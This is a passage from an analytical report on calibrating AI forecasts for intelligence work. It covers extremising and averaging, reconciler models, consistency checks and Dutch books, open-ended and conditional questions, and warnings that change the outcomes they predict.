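In November 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested the same factor again in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Their main interest was consistency between forecasts. A model that answers questions one at a time may give a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least one point and a 50% chance that the same candidate wins by at least five, even though the second outcome can't be more likely than the first.

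For each question, another model wrote related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast them all. A smaller model, the reconciler, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and produced new probabilities. Its training gave roughly equal weight to penalties for the Brier score on past outcomes, logical inconsistency, and distance from the original forecasts.

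| Treatment of GPT-5.1's forecasts | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 makes its own forecasts consistent | +3.98% |
| Log-odds multiplied by √3 | +1.68% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | –2.79% |
| Mean of ten runs | –6.57% |
| Trained reconciler | –9.32% |
| Reconciler without the reasoning | –2.67% |
| Reconciler with ten runs of one question instead of a cluster | –8.88% |

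The original forecasts scored 0.1517, and rescaling them by the factor that had helped the AIA Forecaster raised the score to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs gave 0.1417, and the reconciler gave 0.1375. The reconciler's advantage over simple averaging could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and averaging needs no training.

The last two rows suggest that much of the reconciler's accuracy comes from the written reasoning, since it lost most of its advantage without it. The related questions added little, because the reconciler did nearly as well with ten runs of the same question. A trained model that sees only the questions and GPT-5.1's probabilities could improve those probabilities by less than 3%, which suggests that they contained little error that rescaling can fix.

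Consistency is still useful to an analyst. GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%, so the wording of a question could move a single forecast from one likelihood word to another. Averaging ten runs reduced this gap to 11 points and the reconciler reduced it to 7, while extremising increased it to 27.

### Why the correction stopped helping

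Yuan and colleagues do not test whether the 1.68% loss differs from zero, so the safest reading is that the factor of 1.73 did not help. If the score changes roughly symmetrically around the best factor, a loss at 1.73 means the best factor is below about 1.4. The best factor for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27. Several differences between the two tests could explain the gap.

The AIA Forecaster applied the factor to an average of ten forecasts, while Yuan and colleagues applied it to a single run, as is clear from the score of 0.1517 before correction. Multiplying a single run's log-odds also multiplies its random error, which triples the error's variance. Averaging first removes most of that error and leaves a less extreme forecast, which it makes sense to extremise. Yuan and colleagues had ten runs of every question and could also have rescaled the average, but their published comparison has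 no row for this.

The two systems also had different information. The AIA Forecaster's headline scores on ForecastBench's market questions come from a version that was given the market price, while GPT-5.1 had no access to prices. A forecast anchored to a price may err in a different direction from one based only on news.

The first test used questions from July 2024, only 76 of which came from markets. The second used questions from a different period and gave market questions half of the total weight. The uncorrected forecasts scored much worse in the second test. On harder questions, a forecast of 70% is less likely to be underconfident and in need of raising to 95%.

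Finally, the models themselves differ, and here Murphy has the most direct evidence, because the comparison keeps the benchmark and forecasting agent largely the same. Murphy tried ordinary Platt scaling and a version that adds an offset for each source of questions. In outline, the second correction is

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b+\delta_s,$$

where $\delta_s$ is the offset for source $s$, and the fitting procedure keeps it small unless the data clearly support it. Separate offsets make sense because base rates vary so much. In the conflict database ACLED, about 23% of the questions about any increase in events resolve "yes", compared with almost none about a tenfold increase. A forecast of 20% needs a different correction in each case.

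In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.7 points when the model had access to market prices and other people's forecasts, and by 1.5 points when it did not. The version with offsets raised it by 1.0 and 1.8 points, respectively. If the index started at 70, a gain of one point would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, on similar questions, Murphy found no overall gain distinguishable from noise.

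In one version, Peng and colleagues combined the log-odds of two models, with a learned weight for each. Weights that add up to more than 1 extremise the result, and weights that add up to less than 1 pull it towards 50%. In the nine groups with the most shared questions, the weights of the best pair added up to between 0.65 and 0.85. With a sum of 0.73, two forecasts of 75% become 69%. The models were mostly older ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

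The other version, which weighted the probabilities directly, did better, and its weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. If both models gave 80%, the pooled forecast was between 53% and 64%, and if both gave 20%, it was between 13% and 16%. This lowers every forecast, so the models' forecasts needed correcting partly because they were too high on average. Extremising would have raised their high forecasts further.

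The dispute about hedging may therefore have no general answer. The AIA Forecaster's averages were too cautious, but GPT-5.1's single forecasts apparently were not. Several untrained models in the previous section were overconfident, as were the models tested on KalshiBench, even after allowing for its ambiguous instructions. The assumption that language models hedge is too broad to base a correction on.

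### Using a correction on geopolitical forecasts

On this evidence, an intelligence agency could safely adopt averaging, though it would have to run the model five or ten times per question. Before rescaling, it would need a record showing that the model is consistently overconfident or consistently too cautious on the type of question being forecast. If the model is overconfident about elections and too cautious about ceasefires, a single slope fitted to both will make its forecasts worse for one of them.

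The record also has to be long enough. Suppose a developer fits only the slope $a$, using forecasts of 25% and 75% on $n$ independent questions. If the model is already calibrated, the standard error of the fitted slope is about $2.1/\sqrt n$. With the 34 geopolitical questions in the Polymarket backtest, that is 0.36, so a model that needs no correction could get a fitted slope as low as 0.3 or as high as 1.7. A slope of 1.7 would wrongly turn "likely" into "very likely". With 500 questions, the standard error falls to 0.09. If the events are linked, even more questions are needed.

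A developer with few cases can pull the fitted slope towards 1, which weakens the correction, much as Murphy's method keeps its offsets small. The developer could instead fit the slope on market questions, which are plentiful, and apply it to geopolitics, but the correction may work less well there. The AIA Forecaster lost half of its gain when it used a correction fitted on another set of forecasting questions, and a set about coups would differ far more.

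Any correction is specific to the whole system, so the developer needs to refit it after replacing the model, changing the number of runs or giving the system access to market prices. After a change of model, only a few months of events may be usable for refitting. Until there are enough events, leaving the average uncorrected is a reasonable default.

The danger is greatest for rare events. Multiplying the log-odds by $\sqrt3$ turns a 2% chance of a coup into 0.12%. If 2% was right, this error will barely worsen the Brier score. A hundred such forecasts without a coup would not justify the change, because that happens 13% of the time even when every 2% is correct.

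## Evidence on questions that do not resolve cleanly

Fitting a calibration correction, scoring a forecasting tournament and rewarding a model in training all require known outcomes. Many questions that officials ask intelligence agencies never resolve, or resolve too late for the outcome to be useful.

| Type of question | Example | Obstacle to scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | What will Moscow do next in Moldova? | Nobody has listed the possible answers |
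| Conditional | If European troops deploy to Ukraine, how likely is a Russian attack on them? | The troops may never deploy |
| Long-range | Will China control Taiwan by 2040? | The answer is many years away |
| Hidden fact | Has a leader already decided to invade? | The evidence may never come out |
| Self-defeating warning | Will Russia attack a Baltic state this year? | A government that believes the warning may prevent the attack |

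Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons, while its clients ask about new geopolitical situations on which there is little data.

### Forecasts with free-text answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model, OpenForecaster, to name an outcome instead of choosing "yes" or "no". One of their questions is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model outputs a name and the probability that the name is correct, which is answer confidence about a future event.

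The training questions came from about 248,000 news articles by outlets such as Forbes, CNN and Deutsche Welle. One language model wrote three questions per article. Another removed questions that the article did not clearly settle, picked the best remaining one and rewrote any wording that gave away the answer. Before this rewriting, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. About 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions remained.

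Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while 10,000 fully filtered questions helped more than 30,000 from which Chandak and colleagues had removed only the leaks. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, is retitled *Curating the Future* and focuses on this finding.

During training, another language model judges whether the answer matches the true one. If the forecaster states confidence $q$, its reward is

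$$R = 2\cdot\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q-\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2,$$

which is the reward of Damani and colleagues with a second point for a correct answer. An honest model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p+p^2$ on average, compared with $p^2$ under the original reward. For a guess with a 10% chance, that is 0.11 instead of 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0 under both. The model trained with the original reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, and the extra point reduced this to about 4%. That is useful for warning, where an unlikely but specific possibility is worth more than no answer.

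In a smaller experiment with 20,000 free-text questions, accuracy on new questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%. The average score, which is the reward without the extra point, rose from –0.009 to 0.086. The untrained model could have scored 0.037 by always stating 19% confidence, and the trained one could have scored 0.050 by always stating 22%. The trained model therefore learned a suitable average level of confidence and also something about which of its answers were more likely to be right.

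The gain depended on question format. Training on free-text questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training on yes-or-no questions raised the free-text score only to 0.004. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained the final model on both kinds.

They tested the model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that had not supplied training questions. The model has 8 billion parameters, but it had a better score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times larger. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but slightly less accurate than some other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of the models tested and nearly the best score. The comparison covered only models whose training data ended before May 2025.

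These questions are open-ended in that they don't list possible answers, but the answers are short, and about 65% are names of people or places. For the test set, Chandak and colleagues also dropped questions that a model with web search could not answer after the event. They left out longer forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A useful answer about Moscow's next move in Moldova would probably be a longer forecast of this kind.

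### Calibration carried over to exams

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, without giving it any news. Its calibration improved on all three, although it had been trained only on forecasting.

An intelligence user needs transfer in the opposite direction. Developers have plenty of exam questions with known answers but few resolved crises, so they would like training on exams to improve forecasts of crises.

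Part of the improvement may come simply from stating lower confidence, as with the models trained on mathematics. A model learns to do this when it gets only about one forecasting question in five right.

### Sets of hypotheses

An analyst may want a list of possible developments instead of one best guess. In *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to write ten hypotheses at a time. Their method, SCATTER, rewards hypotheses that are close in meaning to what happened and different from one another. It also rewards each list for differing from the model's other lists, and gives less credit for differences due to implausible hypotheses.

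The next table shows how often at least one hypothesis from Qwen2.5 3B matched a real event in the OpenForecast test set, as judged by a language model.

| Training | One list of ten | 16 lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| Reward for closeness to real events only | 11.8% | 25.7% |
| SCATTER | 8.6% | 30.3% |

Without the reward for variety, the model wrote better individual lists but repeated itself, so additional lists added less. On a second set of 90 questions, SCATTER found a match for 32, compared with 29 for the untrained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chang and colleagues also report a much larger gain on OpenForecast, from 20.6% to 41.9%, using an automatic measure of similarity. But the similarity model used for that measure also supplied the training reward, so the figure probably overstates the gain.

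SCATTER gives no probabilities, and Chang and colleagues did not measure calibration. The share of lists in which a hypothesis appears can't be used as its probability, because the training deliberately spreads the answers out. If a coup appears in 20% of the lists, its chance could be 2% or 60%. A separate forecaster could assign probabilities to the hypotheses, but it would also need an option for "none of these". For the best version in the table, "none of these" would have been correct about 70% of the time, even with up to 160 hypotheses per question.

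### Consistency in place of outcomes

Some errors can be detected before the questions resolve, because the forecasts contradict one another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test forecasts against ten rules of probability in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Here are four of the rules, with invented examples.

| Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | A ceasefire holds until June: 60%. It fails before June: 55%. |
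| A narrower event cannot be likelier than a broader one that includes it | Russia attacks a NATO member: 5%. Russia attacks Estonia: 8%. |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Sanctions: 50%. Retaliation if there are sanctions: 40%. Both: 35%. |
| The overall chance is the weighted average over the cases | Talks fail: 50%. Attack if they fail: 50%. Attack if they succeed: 10%. Attack overall: 45%. |

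In the last two rows, the final number should be 20% and 30%, respectively.

Researchers often measure such errors by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from them, using a set of bets called a Dutch book. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the first ceasefire of the year begins between January and June, 20% that it begins between July and December, and 56% that one begins during the year. A bettor could buy a $1 contract on each half-year for 50 cents in total and sell one on the whole year for 56 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps 6 cents, or 2 cents per $1 contract.

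Contradictory forecasts cannot all be right, but forecasts that fit together can all be wrong. The two invented models below both obey the rules.

| Event | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Troops cross the border by June | 5% | 40% |
| Troops cross the border by December | 10% | 60% |
| No troops cross by December | 90% | 40% |
| Troops cross and reach the capital by December | 2% | 15% |

If troops cross the border by December in 60% of such crises, Model A is dangerously wrong, but no consistency check would detect the error. Paleka and colleagues also point out that a model that always answers 50% passes several of their checks.

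### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Even so, models that forecast more consistently tend to forecast more accurately. The next table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Test | Forecasters | Questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | models from 2024 | forecasting platforms | 0.62 or 0.85, depending on the measure |
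| Paleka and colleagues | models from 2024 | questions written from news | 0.49 or 0.66, depending on the measure |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 models | share returns | 0.91 (ranks) |
| FutureSearch | nine agents | 1,430 yes-or-no questions | 0.85 (ranks) |

The individual checks differed greatly in how well they tracked accuracy. In the tests by Paleka and colleagues, the correlations for the conditional probability rule were 0.69 to 0.92, while those for the rule on opposites were positive on platform questions but slightly negative on news questions. An agency that tested only whether the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100% could therefore pick the wrong model.

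General ability probably explains part of the correlation, since stronger models tend to do better at both tasks. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the models' MMLU error rates with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, somewhat lower than those for the overall consistency measures.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about the next day's returns on individual shares. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Models can therefore differ greatly in consistency but little in accuracy. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold, and adding a relevant news headline also increased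 it. This is a concern for intelligence work, where a file may contain dozens of reports of uneven relevance.

In *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, the forecasting company FutureSearch measures a subtler kind of inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but together they imply that Austria is by far the most likely target. FutureSearch has a model find such oddities and adjust the forecasts, then measures inconsistency by how far the forecasts move. This measure uses no outcomes, and it statistically distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

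However, the adjustments depend on the reviewing model's own beliefs. If that model forecasts well, the size of its adjustments may reflect both how much an agent contradicts itself and how far the agent's forecasts are from a good forecaster's. The reviewer could also share an agent's mistaken assumptions and fail to correct them.

Making forecasts more consistent does not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions and found no reliable gain in accuracy. FutureSearch's adjustments improved all nine agents' Brier scores by at most about 0.003, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues' trained reconciler improved the score, but the score got worse when GPT-5.1 made its own forecasts consistent.

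The results for OpenForecaster are mixed. Chandak and colleagues report that, on questions that resolve by 2028, training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 44% and another by 19%. But their detailed results show reductions of only 15% and 4%, and the probabilities of opposite outcomes were further from adding up to 100% than before training.

A consistency score can help a user choose between models, but none of these studies reports separately how well the score predicts accuracy on geopolitical questions.

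### Conditional and causal questions

Forecasters can score a conditional question only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, 100 such questions yield about ten scores. Prediction markets also refund every bet on a conditional question if the condition does not come true.

In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) described the open problems, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. By this account, the institute had tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question means. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess whether the systems were ahead of an average intelligent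 person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better answer within months.

Officials usually want to know whether an action would change the outcome, which is an even harder question. Suppose half of all crises are severe, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier to 80% of the severe ones and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Attack if a carrier comes | Attack if none comes |
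|---|---|---|
| Severe crisis | 40% | 50% |
| Mild crisis | 5% | 10% |
| All crises, as they occur | 33% | 18% |

Sending a carrier lowers the risk of attack in both severe and less severe crises, yet attacks are more common when a carrier comes, because carriers mostly go to severe crises. A model that answers "33% if a carrier comes, 18% if not" is perfectly calibrated on the conditional questions, but an official who reads the difference as the carrier's effect would keep the carrier at home.

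The experts suggested splitting the forecast by such background conditions, as in the first two rows. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for a model. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters.

The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build and fight empires, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then test whether models confuse conditional and causal questions. A model that avoids this mistake in the game might still make it in questions about real governments.

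A related skill is revising a forecast correctly when new evidence arrives. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally break Bayes' rule, the formula for such revisions, when they answer without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models applied the rule exactly in an invented world of protein experiments, where the prompt described how likely each result was under each hypothesis. An analyst rarely knows how likely a troop movement would be if a leader were bluffing, so applying the rule correctly is only part of revising a geopolitical forecast.

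### Long horizons and hidden intentions

Backtests cannot measure how well a current model forecasts ten years ahead. As FutureSearch points out, the model would have to forecast from a date ten years ago, and it has already read about the decade since. Paleka and colleagues therefore published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can use these checks before the answers are known.

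Consistency can also link a distant forecast to nearer ones. If a model gives a war a 30% chance within ten years and a 15% chance within the first year, the implied risk over the remaining nine years averages only about 2% a year. That is possible, but such a sharp drop needs a justification. The first-year forecasts can be scored soon, though good results on those would not prove that the later ones are sound.

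Forecasting skill may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects such as progress in AI. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one in September. An event given a 5% chance will sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest poor calibration.

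Outcomes provide only indirect evidence about hidden facts. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a leader has secretly decided to invade, and puts the chance of invasion within a year at 50% if the leader has decided and 2% if not. The overall chance of invasion is then $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.02=30.8\%$, which researchers could check over many similar cases. But a 30% chance that the leader has decided and a 98% chance of invasion if so would also give 30.8%, with the 2% figure unchanged. Researchers therefore could not tell which estimate of the leader's intentions was right, even if the invasion forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

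### Warnings that change the outcome

A published forecast can alter the event it describes. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance if a government does nothing and a 20% chance if it reinforces the border, and the government reinforces whenever the forecast is 50% or higher. Any forecast of 50% or higher then lowers the chance to 20%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 70%, so no published number can be calibrated.

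If the government responds more gradually, a calibrated number may exist. If the risk falls steadily from 70% after a forecast of 0% to 20% after a forecast of 100%, say, a forecast of 47% comes true about 47% of the time. However, that number reflects both the attacker's plans and the government's reaction to the forecast. A minister deciding whether to reinforce the border needs causal forecasts of the risk under each policy, 70% without reinforcement and 20% with it, and only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked against an outcome.

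Training a model on outcomes that a warning helped change could do harm. If governments prevent most attacks after a warning that puts the chance at 70%, a developer who counts the prevented attacks as false alarms will teach the model to warn less. Using forecasts that nobody acts on would avoid the problem, but no agency should withhold a credible warning to get cleaner data.

### Tests with analysts

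Experts can judge a model's estimates when there are no outcomes to score them against. Intelligence analysts did not score a model's estimates on questions from their own work in any of the tournaments or backtests described so far. The study of the Iran war came closest, but there the researchers themselves assessed the models' arguments, after the war had begun. Intelligence agencies may have run private tests with their own analysts.

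In a useful test, analysts and models would separately give probabilities and supporting arguments based on the same file. Other analysts would then rate the arguments without knowing their source. This could show whether a model overlooks evidence or treats a rumour as fact, but agreement with analysts would not establish calibration, since both might rely on the same mistaken assumption.

The panel of analysts suggested earlier for training rewards could also settle open-ended questions for a test, but its mistakes would affect the measured calibration. If the panel rules correctly 90% of the time, whatever the true answer, it will rule "yes" on 66% of questions whose right probability was 70%. A test should therefore have two panels rule on some of the same questions, because frequent disagreement would show that the rulings are too unreliable to calibrate against.
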